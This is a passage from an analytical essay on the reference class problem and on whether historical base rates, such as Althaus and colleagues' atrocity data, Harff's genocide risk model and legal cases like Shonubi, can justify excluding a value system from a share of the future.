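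### One doctrine in three classes

A hypothetical religion teaches that the wicked will suffer eternal punishment, and its followers once ruled a state. Suppose that 5 percent of religions lead to severe suffering, compared with 30 percent of doctrines of eternal punishment and 80 percent of doctrines that have held state power. All three figures may be accurate and still support different verdicts. If the threshold for exclusion is 50 percent, a decision-maker who classifies the doctrine as a religion will admit it, while one who classifies it as a doctrine that has held state power will exclude it.

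The logician John Venn described this difficulty in 1876 with the example of John Smith, a consumptive Englishman of fifty. Smith's chance of living to sixty-one depends on whether one uses the rate for consumptives, Englishmen or people of fifty. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later named this the problem of the reference class.

The rates for the three features don't determine the rate among doctrines that have all three, which is the obvious class to use. Suppose there are 400 religions, 20 of them harmful. Forty of the religions teach eternal punishment, and 12 of those are harmful. A hundred doctrines, many of them secular, have held state power, and 80 of those are harmful. If ten doctrines have all three features, all ten could be harmful, or none of them, without changing any of the three rates, so someone has to count how many of the ten are harmful.

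*The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that variants of the reference class problem arise for versions of all the main interpretations of probability, including the view that probabilities are frequencies and the view that they are degrees of belief. So a decision-maker can't avoid the problem by calling .8 a personal estimate rather than a frequency.

The problem also gives a great deal of power to whoever chooses the class. Cheng points out in *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* that statistics are easy to manipulate if no principle favors one classification over another. A person could use accurate figures either to exclude the invented doctrine or to save it.

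### Charles Shonubi's seven earlier trips

The best-known legal example is a dispute over a drug courier's sentence. On December 10, 1991, Charles Shonubi arrived at Kennedy Airport in New York from Lagos. Over the next two days he passed 103 balloons containing 427.4 grams of heroin. A jury convicted him of importing and possessing it. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, his sentence also depended on drugs from related, uncharged trips. The trial judge found that Shonubi had made seven earlier smuggling trips, but nobody knew how much he had carried on them.

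The judge first multiplied 427.4 grams by eight and sentenced Shonubi to 151 months. The last trip alone would have meant 78 to 97 months. In 1993 the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit rejected the multiplication and asked for "specific evidence," such as drug records, admissions or live testimony. The judge then obtained the records of 117 other Nigerian heroin swallowers arrested at the same airport during the period of Shonubi's eight trips. Experts estimated his total from these records, using different assumptions about how couriers behave.

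| Assumption about the seven earlier trips | Total for all eight trips |
|---|---|
| Shonubi always carried as much as on the last trip | 3,419 grams |
| Each load was like one picked at random from the 117 other couriers | more than 3,140 grams, with a probability of .75 |
| He began with the smallest load among the 117 and increased it in equal steps | 1,930 grams |
| He began with the same small load but learned more slowly | 1,479 grams |

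The assumption about learning came from an expert on the court's own panel, who filled 103 balloons with a pound of powdered sugar and thought about swallowing them. The assumption mattered because a total above three kilograms put a courier in a higher sentencing band than a total between one and three. The judge settled on one to three kilograms, added the increase that the guidelines required for Shonubi's perjury at trial, and again arrived at a sentence of 151 months.

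The appeal court reversed him a second time. Newman (1997), in *United States v. Shonubi*, explained that specific evidence had to concern Shonubi's own drug dealings, whereas the new estimate rested on "what 117 other people had done." The court ordered a sentence based on the 427.4 grams alone, again with the increase for perjury, and the judge reduced the term to 97 months. In his last opinion in *United States v. Shonubi*, the judge, Weinstein (1997), called the result just but found no basis for the rule behind it. The Federal Rules of Evidence treat anything as relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable, and have no separate category for specific evidence. The Second Circuit still requires specific evidence of the quantity, or evidence from which a court can logically extrapolate it, as in *United States v. Pauling* (2019).

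*Is It a Crime to Belong to a Reference Class?* (Colyvan, Regan and Ferson 2001) used Shonubi's case to raise the reference class problem. He belonged to the class of Nigerian heroin swallowers at Kennedy Airport, but also to the class of couriers of every nationality and the class of people who had made the trip seven times without getting caught. It is hard to say why the first class was the right one, except that the government had records of it. In *Are You Burdened by Your Reference Classes?*, Tillers (2004) observed that the earlier paper's title is a little unfair to the judge. The judge used the class to set a punishment and not to decide whether Shonubi had committed a crime, though the class statistics would still have kept him in prison for another four and a half years.

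The appeal court did accept one extrapolation. A chemist had weighed the heroin in only four of the 103 balloons and multiplied the average by 103. Nobody objected at the time, and Michael Finkelstein, a statistician for the defense, later explained that this was sounder than the estimate for the earlier trips because the chemist picked the four balloons at random, so they probably resembled the rest. The 117 couriers' trips were not a random sample of smuggling trips, because each courier had been caught. If heavier loads made arrest more likely, an estimate based on their records would be too high for trips that went undetected.

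### Ways of choosing a class

Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Kotsoglou (2022), in *The Specific Evidence Rule*, illustrates the idea with James Smith, who wonders whether he will survive his sixty-fifth birthday. Knowing that he comes from Liverpool helps if life expectancy there differs from that of the English in general, and knowing that he comes from a leafy part of Liverpool helps if that changes the figure again. But there is always another detail to add, and eventually the class contains only James Smith. Its rate is then either 0 or 1, depending on whether he survives, so it can't help predict whether he will.

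If we insist on reliable statistics, we have to stop narrowing the class earlier, often much too early for it to be useful. A narrower class resembles the case more closely, but its rate is less certain because it has fewer members. If eight of the ten doctrines with all three features were harmful, the rate would be 80 percent, but the usual 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 44 to 97 percent, even if those ten were a random sample of such doctrines. If 80 out of a hundred were harmful, the interval would run from about 71 to 87 percent.

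Franklin, in *The objective Bayesian conceptualisation of proof and reference class problems*, draws on data mining and suggests choosing the features that are relevant to prediction. For example, an appraiser should compare houses with the same number of bathrooms, because that number helps predict the sale price, but need not match the owners' eye color. Cheng's solution uses statistical methods for choosing between models. Adding a feature to a model never makes it fit the past cases worse, but some of the improvement is usually coincidence. These methods therefore penalize each added feature and keep it only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty.

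These proposals would rule out some abuses, such as excluding a doctrine because 80 percent of the doctrines whose names begin with the same letter were harmful. They work best for houses, where there are thousands of sales and everybody agrees what a price is. But there are far fewer doctrines, historians disagree about which harms to attribute to them, and these methods can only be used to choose among features that somebody has recorded.

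The history of state power seems the most relevant of the invented doctrine's three features, because a share of the future is a kind of power. Many of the religions in the 5 percent class may have been harmless only because they never had the chance to do much harm. But doctrines that won control of a state may have been unusually ruthless, in which case 80 percent would be too high for a doctrine that received its share by agreement. If the invented doctrine's followers once ruled, a historian could also find out what they did, which would be evidence about the doctrine itself.

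Some choice of reference class seems unavoidable. Rhee (2007), in *Probability, Policy and the Problem of Reference Class*, concludes that the objectivity of the resulting numbers is illusory, since choosing between classes is often itself an inductive judgment. Nance (2007), in *The Reference Class Problem and Mathematical Models of Inference*, agrees that the choice takes judgment but denies that this makes formal analysis useless. Nance's view seems better for someone who has to act anyway, because a stated class, such as "80 percent of doctrines that have held state power", at least shows critics which choice to challenge.

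Steele and Colyvan show how to include the doubt in the probability itself. They call it meta-uncertainty, or uncertainty about the statistical model that produced a figure. One of their examples is a 1972 murder. Three decades later, a search of 338,000 DNA profiles matched John Puckett. An expert put the chance that a random person would match at 1 in 1.1 million, but that figure leaves out the chance that somebody contaminated the sample or made a mistake in the laboratory. If such mistakes produced a false match even once in a thousand tests, the match would be only about a thousand times as likely if Puckett was guilty as if he was innocent, rather than 1.1 million times.

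Doubt about the right class can be handled in a similar way, by weighting each class's rate by one's confidence that it is the best guide. A decision-maker who gives the religions a weight of .2, the doctrines of eternal punishment .3 and the doctrines with state power .5 gets

.2 × .05 + .3 × .30 + .5 × .80 = .50.

Swapping the first and last weights gives about .28. The weights are a matter of judgment, so averaging doesn't solve the reference class problem, but it does prevent someone from treating .8 as the only possible answer. Steele and Colyvan add that if a model has the wrong causal structure, there may be no reason to give its results any weight in the average.

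Kotsoglou concludes, more radically, that no amount of statistical refinement can determine when to judge an individual by a class. In his view, a legal system's demand for specific evidence reflects a political commitment to personal autonomy. He quotes Martin Latsis, an official of the Soviet secret police in Ukraine, who told interrogators not to look for evidence of what the accused had done but to ask first what class he belonged to. This powerful warning about people applies less directly to doctrines, which have no autonomy to respect, and it leaves open whether the rate for a class is a good estimate for one of its members.

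### The burglar and the burglary

Even when everyone agrees on the class, its rate may not be the right evidence about one of its members. In *Profiling vs. Case-Specific Evidence*, Di Bello and colleagues argue this about profile evidence, such as a criminal record, which has a plausible causal link to a type of crime. Neither walking down a sidewalk where everyone else is dealing drugs nor sitting in the stands at the rodeo counts as a profile.

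They begin with the case for using such evidence. Suppose that people with a previous burglary conviction commit 80 percent of the burglaries in an area but make up only 1 percent of the population. A suspect has such a conviction. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if he is guilty divided by its probability if he is innocent, is then roughly

.80 / .01 = 80.

If footprints at the scene had already made his guilt as likely as not, his record would raise the odds to 80 to 1, a probability of about 99 percent. The same reasoning gives a ratio of about 15 for the Hmong ancestry of the Vue brothers.

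Di Bello and colleagues object that these ratios concern the generic hypothesis that the suspect commits a burglary at some time and place, while a trial concerns the specific hypothesis that he committed this burglary. The denominator, the share of innocent people who have a record, is about the same for both hypotheses, roughly 1 percent, because burglary is so rare that nearly everyone innocent of this burglary is innocent of all of them. But the numerator, the share of guilty people who have a record, may differ, because people with records commit a larger share of some kinds of burglary than of others.

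Di Bello and colleagues illustrate this with four contexts, each accounting for a quarter of all burglaries. People with records commit 40 percent of the daytime burglaries in wealthy areas and 70 percent of the nighttime ones. In poor areas they commit 90 percent by day and 95 percent by night. The average is about 74 percent, which gives a generic ratio of 74. If the burglary took place in a wealthy area during the day, the correct figure is 40 percent and the ratio is 40. Di Bello and colleagues conclude that the specific ratio is "unknown" to someone who doesn't know the context, and that this person has no justified estimate because the figure could be anywhere from 40 to 95 percent.

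### Using the average

Di Bello and colleagues reject the reply that someone who doesn't know the context should use the average. On that reply, if each context accounts for a quarter of burglaries, this burglary has a one in four chance of belonging to each, and the laws of probability give an average of 74 percent. Di Bello and colleagues compare the profile to an eyewitness. If nobody knows how far away the witness stood, how good the light was or whether he was wearing his glasses, they think we should admit that we can't tell whether his testimony is evidence at all.

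This seems too strict. If you had to search one of two streets for a missing child, and a stranger had reported seeing her in one of them, you would start there without asking about the stranger's glasses. The example with four contexts also counts against the conclusion. The ratio is at least 40 in every context, so a record would raise a suspect's probability of guilt from 50 percent to between 97.6 and 99 percent. The exact ratio is unknown but known to be large. For a record to be worthless as evidence, people with records would have to commit only 1 percent of the burglaries in that context, the same as their share of the population. Later in the paper, Di Bello and colleagues describe the specific ratio as close to one. That is a different claim from saying that it is unknown, and their example doesn't support it.

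They also consider a suspect who is 50 percent likely to be guilty on the case-specific evidence. Infallible evidence then shows that he commits a burglary somewhere at some time. They say it isn't clear how this would raise the probability that he committed the one in question. But anyone guilty of this burglary has committed a burglary, and most people innocent of it never commit one. If one in twenty suspects innocent of this burglary commits another, the new evidence multiplies the odds of guilt by 20 and raises the probability to about 95 percent.

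The averaging reply is weaker when the context is known but its rate is not, as is usual in a trial. The police normally know that a burglary took place by day in a wealthy area, but they lack a separate figure for such burglaries. The overall average may still be the best starting point, but only if there is no reason to think that this context is unusual. A defendant could provide such a reason, even without a figure, by showing that daytime burglars in wealthy areas tend to be skilled people who have never been caught.

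Di Bello and colleagues could make a stronger case by considering how likely an innocent suspect is to have a burglary conviction. If the police stop only people with burglary convictions, every suspect has one, so the conviction can't help distinguish the guilty from the innocent. Counting it at trial would use it twice, because the police already used it to select the suspects.

In *United States v. Neng Vue*, the prosecution took a rate from one context and applied it in another. Di Bello and colleagues place the events in Minneapolis, but according to Arnold (1994), officers arrested the brothers in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, about 235 miles from their home in the Twin Cities. They were leaving a rented apartment where a parcel of baskets with raw opium woven into them had just arrived from Thailand, addressed to "Tom Brown." The 95 percent figure was a customs supervisor's estimate,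 and he said under cross-examination that it referred to opium bound for the Twin Cities. The appeal court thought the evidence at trial sufficient to sustain the convictions, but reversed them because it considered such testimony "highly improper."

The ratio of 15 also compares smugglers with the general population, but the jury needed to compare guilty people with innocent people who might have been found collecting this parcel. The brothers said that they had rented the apartment for another brother and two of his friends, who were also immigrants from Laos, and that the friends had arranged the delivery. If most opium smugglers in the region were Hmong, most of the innocent relatives and acquaintances they involved were probably Hmong too. If the proportion among such people was 90 percent, the ratio would be .95 / .90, or about 1.06, and a 50 percent probability of guilt would rise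 only to about 51 percent. The brothers' ancestry was almost worthless as evidence because innocent people in their position were nearly as likely as smugglers to be Hmong.

### Past guilt and future harm

The distinction between generic and specific hypotheses still holds despite these criticisms, and it supports using class statistics to decide whether to exclude a value system. Such decisions usually rest on a generic prediction, that the system will cause severe suffering somewhere, at some time. Di Bello and colleagues accept that a profile can be strong evidence for such hypotheses, including ones about the future.

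Di Bello and colleagues compare two scenes. In the first, someone walks into an area with a high crime rate and becomes more alert. In the second, the same person has just been robbed, sees two men nearby, and decides to restrain and search the one whose ethnic background is associated with such areas. Di Bello and colleagues take no position on whether either action is morally justified. They argue that the first is a precaution based on a general risk, while in the second the person attributes a particular robbery to a particular man without any evidence that he did it. Yin (2022), in *The Probative Values and Pitfalls of Drug Courier Profiles as Probabilistic Evidence*, defends a similar division in the law. A traveler who fits a courier profile is significantly more likely than a random person to be a courier. Yin thinks this can justify using the profile to investigate, but agrees with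 the majority of courts that profiles should generally not be admitted as evidence at trial.

The appeal court's objection in *Shonubi* is also much weaker when the question is about the future. The court could reasonably ask for records of what Shonubi had done on his seven trips, because the trips had already happened, but there are no such records of what a value system will do with a share it hasn't received.

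A decision about a whole class depends even less on whether the rate carries over to each member. In the running example, a rule that excludes all hundred systems prevents 80 harmful inclusions even if no one can tell which 80 they are. The rate has to be right for the class as a whole, in the circumstances where the rule will apply. The problem of the single case arises again if someone finds a feature that divides the hundred into safer and more dangerous groups.

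Generic predictions have their own weakness, because almost all of them come true over a long enough future. Suppose one value system has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in any given century, and another has a 5 percent chance. If these chances stay constant and independent, then over a hundred centuries the first has a 63 percent chance of causing at least one catastrophe and the second a 99 percent chance. With a threshold of .5, the rule would exclude both. "Severe suffering at some time" is therefore too vague a description of the harm. The decision-maker needs to predict roughly how much suffering a system would cause and over what period, which requires some of the specificity that generic predictions seemed to avoid.

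### Rates from a world of states and wars

The four burglary contexts raise a more serious problem for forecasts. A base rate is an average over the circumstances in which the past cases occurred. Suppose that systems of some type lead to severe suffering 90 percent of the time when their holders gain power during a war, and 40 percent of the time when they gain power in peace. If four-fifths of the past cases occurred in wartime, the overall rate is

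.8 × .90 + .2 × .40 = .80.

Suppose that only a tenth of future cases will occur in wartime. The rate falls to .1 × .90 + .9 × .40, or .45, although the systems are the same. A decision-maker who kept using .8 would be assuming that a rate stays the same when the context changes, which is the mistake Di Bello and colleagues warn against.

In this example, the decision-maker can correct the rate because both contexts have a history. A future with far greater technology might have none. No doctrine has governed people who could live for thousands of years, or controlled the resources of another planet. The past cases are then less like the chemist's four balloons and more like the 117 couriers, a collection that history happened to produce under conditions that may not recur. The averaging reply is also much weaker here. The burglary investigator could average over four contexts because each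 had a known rate and a known share of burglaries, but a context that has never occurred has no rate to include. So although the claim that the relevant probability is unknown was too strong for the burglary, it is much more plausible for the distant future.

The past rate could be too high or too low for a future doctrine. Greater wealth might remove some of the conditions that made past doctrines violent, such as famine, invasion and competition for land. But technology could also remove some of the limits on past cruelty. Regimes have needed soldiers and guards who were willing to obey, they have lost wars, and their leaders have died. A doctrine with a secure share of the future might face none of these limits. The loss from wrongly including a doctrine also depends on how much worse the harm could become, which a past rate doesn't measure.

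A poorly known rate can still decide some cases. In the wartime example, any mixture of war and peace gives a probability between .4 and .9. If the threshold for exclusion is .1, the decision-maker should exclude the system whatever the mixture, unless the new conditions would make it far safer than it ever was in peacetime. If the threshold is .8, the past rate doesn't determine whether to exclude it. The uncertainty also matters a lot for classes with low rates, because a class at 5 percent could easily cross a threshold of .1 when conditions change.

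Some rates are more likely than others to hold when conditions change. If the followers of a doctrine committed massacres because they were competing for farmland, the rate may fall once farmland no longer matters. But if they thought the victims deserved to suffer, better technology would give them more effective ways to inflict that suffering. In the invented example, the 30 percent rate for doctrines of eternal punishment comes from a world in which believers had to leave eternal punishment to God. That rate could be far too low for a world in which people could carry it out themselves.

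## What the record of mass violence shows about types of ideology

The 30 percent rate for doctrines of eternal punishment and the 80 percent rate in the running example were both invented. The fullest attempt to find out which real ideologies have done the most harm is *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, by Althaus and colleagues, who also doubt that fanatics can take part usefully in joint reflection. They compiled a list of atrocities since 1800 and ran a survey in six countries. Their main conclusion about the past is fairly secure, but it doesn't supply the base rate that a class rule needs.

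### Who did the killing since 1800

Althaus and colleagues classify ideologies by how their followers think rather than by doctrine. Nazis, Stalinists and religious fundamentalists had incompatible doctrines but shared the three traits that define fanaticism: certainty, hatred of an evil "them" and a readiness to use violence. Their certainty usually came from trust in an authority they considered infallible, such as a scripture, a leader or the Party. The traits vary in strength, and the most dangerous fanatics have all three to a high degree. A Nazi who was open to evidence might change his mind, and a hateful movement that rejected violence would do much less damage.

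The list covers 116 episodes of intentional mass killing, with more than 100,000 deaths each and 266 million in total. The ten worst account for 181 million. Althaus and colleagues judge that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten, including the Taiping Rebellion and the killings under Stalin, Mao and Hitler. The other two are the First World War and King Leopold's rule in the Congo, which they attribute mainly to geopolitical competition and greed. They also classified the perpetrators of all episodes with more than 500,000 deaths, which together killed 253 million people. Fanatical actors were responsible for 174 million of these deaths (69 percent) and non-fanatical actors for 40 million (16 percent). Totalitarian regimes accounted for 60 percent and democracies for less than 3 percent.

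Some of these figures depend on debatable choices. The Second World War fills three of the ten places, and merging them would change eight out of ten to six out of eight. Adjusting for world population would probably add the Napoleonic Wars and reduce the eight to seven. Althaus and colleagues left out famines they consider unintended, including about 30 million deaths in Mao's Great Leap Forward and 25 to 30 million in British India. Adding both and attributing only the first to fanatics would lower the fanatics' share from 69 to about 66 percent. The death tolls are also very uncertain. In *Ideology and Mass Killing*, Leader Maynard (2022) estimates that mass killings since 1900 have killed between 80 and 200 million people. Still, overturning the finding that fanatics did most of the killing would take a lot of reclassification.

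### Eight atrocities, but how many movements?

The probability that one of the ten worst atrocities involved fanaticism is eight out of ten. A decision-maker considering a fanatical value system instead needs to know the probability that such a system will lead to an atrocity. In court, confusing two such probabilities is known as the prosecutor's fallacy. In the burglary example, people with a previous conviction committed 80 percent of the burglaries, but it doesn't follow that 80 percent of people with a conviction will commit another burglary.

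To get the number we need, we would have to count all the fanatical movements since 1800, including those that killed nobody. Suppose a different movement was responsible for each of the eight atrocities. The rate would then be 40 percent if there were 20 fanatical movements in total, but 2 percent if there were 400. Althaus and colleagues don't offer such a count, and it would be hard to make one, because historians write much less about hateful sects that dissolved without killing anyone than about movements that seized a state and killed millions.

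The rate of grave harm also depends on whether we count people or states. Althaus and colleagues count hundreds of millions of people as fanatics today, and nearly all of them will presumably never kill anyone. But the essay also lists Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as authoritarian states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies. The rate is probably tiny among the people and high among the states. States are the better comparison for a value system with a share of the future, but few fanatical movements have ever controlled one.

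We can still learn something about relative danger from the list. Suppose that there have been 4,000 movements since 1800 and that 400 of them were fanatical. Then 8 of the 400 fanatical movements each caused one of the ten worst atrocities, compared with 2 of the other 3,600. Fanatical movements would be 36 times as dangerous as the rest, although 98 percent of them would have had no part in any of the ten.

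A rate of 2 percent could still justify exclusion if the threshold were as low as 1 percent. But the argument would then depend on how terrible the worst outcomes are, and most of the excluded systems would never have caused one.

### A class defined partly by violence

Even a complete count would have a problem, because willingness to use violence is part of the definition of fanaticism. A movement that is certain of its doctrine and hates outsiders, but renounces violence and never harms anyone, doesn't count as fanatical, so it can't lower the rate of atrocity among fanatical movements. If a similar movement turns to killing, it is included and raises the rate. Some of the connection between fanaticism and atrocity is therefore true by definition.

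This objection has limits. Being willing to kill isn't the same as killing, and people can kill on a huge scale without being fanatics, as Leopold's agents did. Observers can also detect the willingness in advance. Althaus and colleagues point out that Hitler displayed all three traits in *Mein Kampf*, which he published eight years before he came to power, and that Lenin called for "a desperate, bloody war of extermination" in 1906. But they picked these texts knowing what the two men went on to do. A fairer test would give coders the early writings of many movements, including ones that came to nothing, with the names removed. If the coders' ratings predicted which movements killed, that would justify using the class in a forecast.

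The definition also limits the 69 percent figure to actors whom someone has already judged to be fanatical. The figure doesn't measure the rate among religions, communist parties or nationalist movements in general, so a decision-maker who knows only that a doctrine is religious can't use it.

### Anti-communists and Mongols

Using this record also requires deciding who was a fanatic. In online discussions of the essay, one reader raised the Indonesian massacres of 1965–66, a purge of communists that Western governments encouraged and that killed between 500,000 and a million people. The reader argued that a confident ideology whose followers see it as rational and benevolent, such as liberalism, can be as dangerous as open zealotry. One of the authors agreed that the United States bore substantial responsibility, but replied that the main cause was fanatical anti-communism. On this view,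 liberal principles weren't to blame, because liberal democracies had failed to live up to them.

The reply may be right about Indonesia, but it shows a weakness in the method. If liberals who support a massacre count as fanatics because they supported it, no massacre can count against liberalism. Other readers noticed that communists make the same excuse for Stalin. The author answered that liberal governments have to get around their own courts, legislatures and press to commit atrocities, whereas Leninists set out to abolish such checks. This difference is important and fits the small share of deaths under democracies. But it is as much about institutions as beliefs, so a class based on beliefs alone would miss part of what makes some systems safer.

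Another dispute was about whether ideology causes mass violence. A reader argued that the Mongols conquered an empire without thinking their enemies evil, and compared ideology to a little man riding an elephant that would trample just as many people without him. For example, Germany's grievances after the First World War might have led to another war in any case. The author replied that the Holocaust, the Great Purge and the Cultural Revolution would plausibly not have happened without fanaticism, which the reader had already conceded about the Purge. The essay itself claims only that fanaticism was among the handful of most important causes in each of the eight cases. That is enough to justify worrying about fanatics, but not to estimate how many deaths their exclusion would have prevented, because some of the wars might have happened anyway.

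### Who wants to create hell?

Unlike the list of atrocities, the survey has a denominator, but it measures what people say rather than what they do. Althaus and colleagues questioned 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and analyzed answers from 1,084 of them. They dropped anyone who failed an attention check, didn't report answering with complete honesty or gave no valid adult age. They also asked what proportion of humanity deserves an extremely happy life and what proportion deserves unbearable pain forever, and dropped people whose two answers added up to more than 110 percent.

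Participants rated three statements on a seven-point scale. One was that we should create hell, if it doesn't exist, to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. The others were that the world should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever, and that the participant would create such a system if possible. Because people often agree with such statements carelessly, Althaus and colleagues counted only those who also chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and who said that at least 1 percent of humanity deserves it.

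| Statement | United States, Britain, Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia, Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell if it doesn't exist | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have such a system | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system | 7–11% | 16–23% |

Althaus and colleagues warn that answers to abstract hypotheticals are known to be unreliable, that online samples don't represent whole countries, that translation can change a question's meaning, and that participants may rush to earn more per hour. The Pakistani sample was the least reliable, with only 13 percent of it remaining after the exclusions. Just over half of the participants there agreed with creating hell, a quarter also chose "forever," and only 10.5 percent met all three conditions. Stricter criteria left 748 people across the six countries, and the results were similar but somewhat less punitive.

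It is disturbing that so many people gave these answers consistently, even if few would act on them. But the results don't reveal much about types of value system. Britain and China both have atheist or agnostic majorities, yet they fall in different columns of the table, and Pakistan falls in a different column from the other two Muslim-majority countries. The difference between the columns is also hard to interpret, because the British and American participants came largely from one recruitment platform and the others from another. Agreement with creating hell correlated only modestly (.26 to .37) with fanatical attitudes, such as believing that some sources are always correct and should never be doubted. If a decision-maker excluded people by religion or nationality based on this survey, most of those excluded would not consistently hold the view used to justify excluding them.

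### Which collapsing states turn to mass murder

To estimate a base rate for conduct, researchers need to include cases in which the conduct did not occur. Harff (2003), in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, studied 126 internal wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. In 35 of them, or 28 percent, the authorities or a rival force went on to commit genocide or "politicide," the attempt to destroy a political group. Harff compared conditions in these cases with those in the other 91, measured one year before the killing began.

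One of these conditions was whether the ruling elite held an exclusionary ideology, meaning a belief system with some overriding purpose that justifies restricting, persecuting or eliminating certain categories of people. Examples include strict Marxism–Leninism, Islamic rule under Shari'a law, doctrines of ethnic superiority, rigid anti-communism and strict secular nationalism. A second team of coders repeated the classification. The category is broader than the one Althaus and colleagues use, and it avoids part of the dispute over Indonesia because it already includes anti-communists.

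Harff found six risk factors. Each factor's odds ratio is the odds of mass murder when the factor is present divided by the odds when it is absent, with the other factors held constant. Trade and past upheaval vary by degree, so their odds ratios compare countries at a riskier level with countries at a safer one.

| Risk factor | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Autocracy | 3.50 |
| An earlier genocide or politicide | 3.39 |
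| Little foreign trade | 2.58 |
| Ruling elite from an ethnic minority | 2.56 |
| Exclusionary ideology | 2.55 |
| More political upheaval in the past 15 years | 1.70 |

In a collapsing state with none of these factors, the probability of mass murder was 2.8 percent. With an exclusionary ideology alone, it was 6.9 percent. If we multiply the odds again for autocracy, it rises to about 20 percent. With every factor except an exclusionary ideology it was 79 percent, and with all six, 90 percent. So an exclusionary ideology more than doubles the probability when no other factor is present, but adds only 11 percentage points when all the others are.

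The estimate for ideology is also imprecise. Its p-value is .07, so the data are compatible with anything from no effect to an odds ratio of about 7. But the estimate stayed between 2.26 and 2.55 when Harff tried other versions of the model, which suggests that it doesn't depend on one choice of variables.

Harff doesn't report how many of the 126 cases involved an exclusionary ideology, but the published figures allow a rough estimate of the rate of mass murder among them. The overall odds were 35 to 91, or .38. If exclusionary ideologies were rare, the odds for other states would have been close to this, and multiplying by the odds ratio of 2.55 gives .98, or a probability of just under 50 percent. If half the states had exclusionary ideologies, the rates would be about 37 percent for those states and 19 percent for the others. The true rate for exclusionary states could be somewhat higher,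 because they were also more likely to be autocracies and to have a history of upheaval.

These states were all in serious trouble, and many exclusionary regimes never reach that point. Harff names 18 countries as examples of such regimes and also mentions some Latin American military regimes as a group. Seven of the 18 (39 percent) appear in the study's list of genocides and politicides: Algeria, China, Indonesia, Iran, Iraq, Serbia and Sudan. The other 11 include East Germany, Taiwan, Saudi Arabia and Bhutan. The 18 are illustrations rather than a representative sample, and adding the Latin American regimes would probably raise the percentage.

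### Predicting cases that haven't happened yet

Harff's model correctly classified 26 of the 35 cases of mass murder and 66 of the 91 other cases. Mass murder therefore followed only 26 of its 51 warnings, about half, even though the model used six kinds of information about countries that were already collapsing. Some mistakes were due to timing. The model missed Chile in 1973 because the country was still a democracy a year earlier, before General Pinochet overthrew the government. A decision-maker who classifies value systems by the beliefs of those now in charge could make the same mistake.

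The model had an advantage in this test because its odds ratios came from the same cases. Hazlett (2011), in *New Lessons Learned?*, re-evaluated it with more than ten years of new data and found that it did not produce a usable forecast without adjustments. This is a common problem with models that use several factors to explain a few dozen events. The figure of 90 percent for states with all six factors is therefore probably too high as a forecast, although such states are still clearly more dangerous than others.

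A different way of sorting atrocities makes other types of ideology look dangerous. *Isolating the Roles of Religion, Ethnicity, and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities* (Eswaran, 2021) covers events since 1800 with at least 1,000 deaths, including killings in colonies, the killing of civilians in war and the willful neglect of famines. Democracies committed fewer atrocities than autocracies, but Christian liberal democracies did not. The data did not support the popular idea that Islam is more violent than Christianity, and after the Second World War Christianity was associated with the most deaths of any major religion.

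These findings are no better as base rates, because Eswaran mostly studied how many people died once an atrocity was under way, not how often groups of each type commit one. Eswaran also describes the results as correlations. But the findings are a useful warning to anyone who thinks the historical record obviously counts against one religion. Whether liberal democracies look safe depends partly on whether colonial killings and neglected famines are included.

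### How high a base rate does the evidence support?

None of this evidence supports a base rate near 80 percent for broad types such as religion, communism or nationalism. For exclusionary ideologies in states that are already collapsing, a reasonable estimate of the rate of genocide or politicide is 35 to 50 percent. The rate should be lower for exclusionary regimes in general, since many of them never face a civil war or a collapse. A rate of 80 percent or more appears only when nearly all of Harff's factors are present, and most of those factors, such as foreign trade and past upheaval, describe a country's circumstances rather than its rulers' values.

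Movements that have all three fanatical traits and full control of a state are the most likely to have a very high rate of atrocities. The regimes of Hitler, Stalin, Mao and the Khmer Rouge all killed on an enormous scale. Probably more than half of such regimes commit atrocities, but this estimate is based on famous cases, which are famous largely because of the killing. A decision-maker also can't tell from a doctrine's name or subject whether a movement belongs to this class. Someone would have to find out whether the adherents are certain, whom they hate and what they are willing to do.

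Whether these rates justify exclusion depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 10 percent, an exclusionary ideology in a collapsing state would fall below it if no other risk factor were present, but above it if the state were also an autocracy. At 50 percent, an exclusionary ideology on its own would probably not be enough to justify exclusion, even in a collapsing state.

Mass killing is also a narrower harm than severe suffering. Althaus and colleagues note that North Korea's government has caused "only" a few hundred thousand deaths in recent decades, while most of the country's 26 million people live in misery. Apartheid South Africa is one of Harff's exclusionary regimes but isn't on the list of genocides. Exclusionary regimes must therefore cause severe suffering at a higher rate than they commit genocide, perhaps a much higher one. Part of the difference would again be due to the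 definition, because these regimes' ideologies justify persecution.

Counting harm to animals raises the rate of grave harm for ordinary value systems too. Althaus and colleagues left factory farming out of their data, partly for practical reasons, though they call it arguably the largest moral catastrophe of our time. Most value systems that nobody considers fanatical permit it. If animal suffering counts, the systems that would take over an excluded system's share may also be very likely to cause grave harm. In that case, excluding the fanatical system would prevent less suffering than its own base rate suggests.

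## What individualized evidence about a value system looks like

The historical studies don't support a base rate near 80 percent for any broad type of ideology, so a decision-maker who wants to exclude a particular value system will usually need evidence about that system. It isn't obvious what such evidence could be. A witness can see a bus hit someone, but can't see a doctrine cause someone's actions. People act for many reasons besides their doctrine, including fear, poverty and the orders of an ambitious leader.

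The decision-maker can look at what the doctrine prescribes, what its holders did when they had power, and how they treated members who dissented or left. The decision-maker can also look at whether the holders have revised the doctrine and kept their agreements. But conduct is evidence about a value system only to the extent that the doctrine explains it. Courts have had to decide whether doctrine explained conduct when governments wanted to ban a political party or imprison its members.

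### Names and texts

Turkish law once prohibited parties from calling themselves "communist," "anarchist," "fascist," "theocratic" or "national socialist." This was a pure class rule, because a party could be dissolved for its name alone. In 1991 Turkey's Constitutional Court applied the rule to the United Communist Party of Turkey, although it found that the party accepted political pluralism and universal suffrage. The court also based the dissolution on the party's program, which distinguished between a Turkish and a Kurdish nation. When the party and its leaders complained to the European Court of Human Rights, the government defended the ban by arguing from type, submitting that communism "invariably presupposed seizing power."

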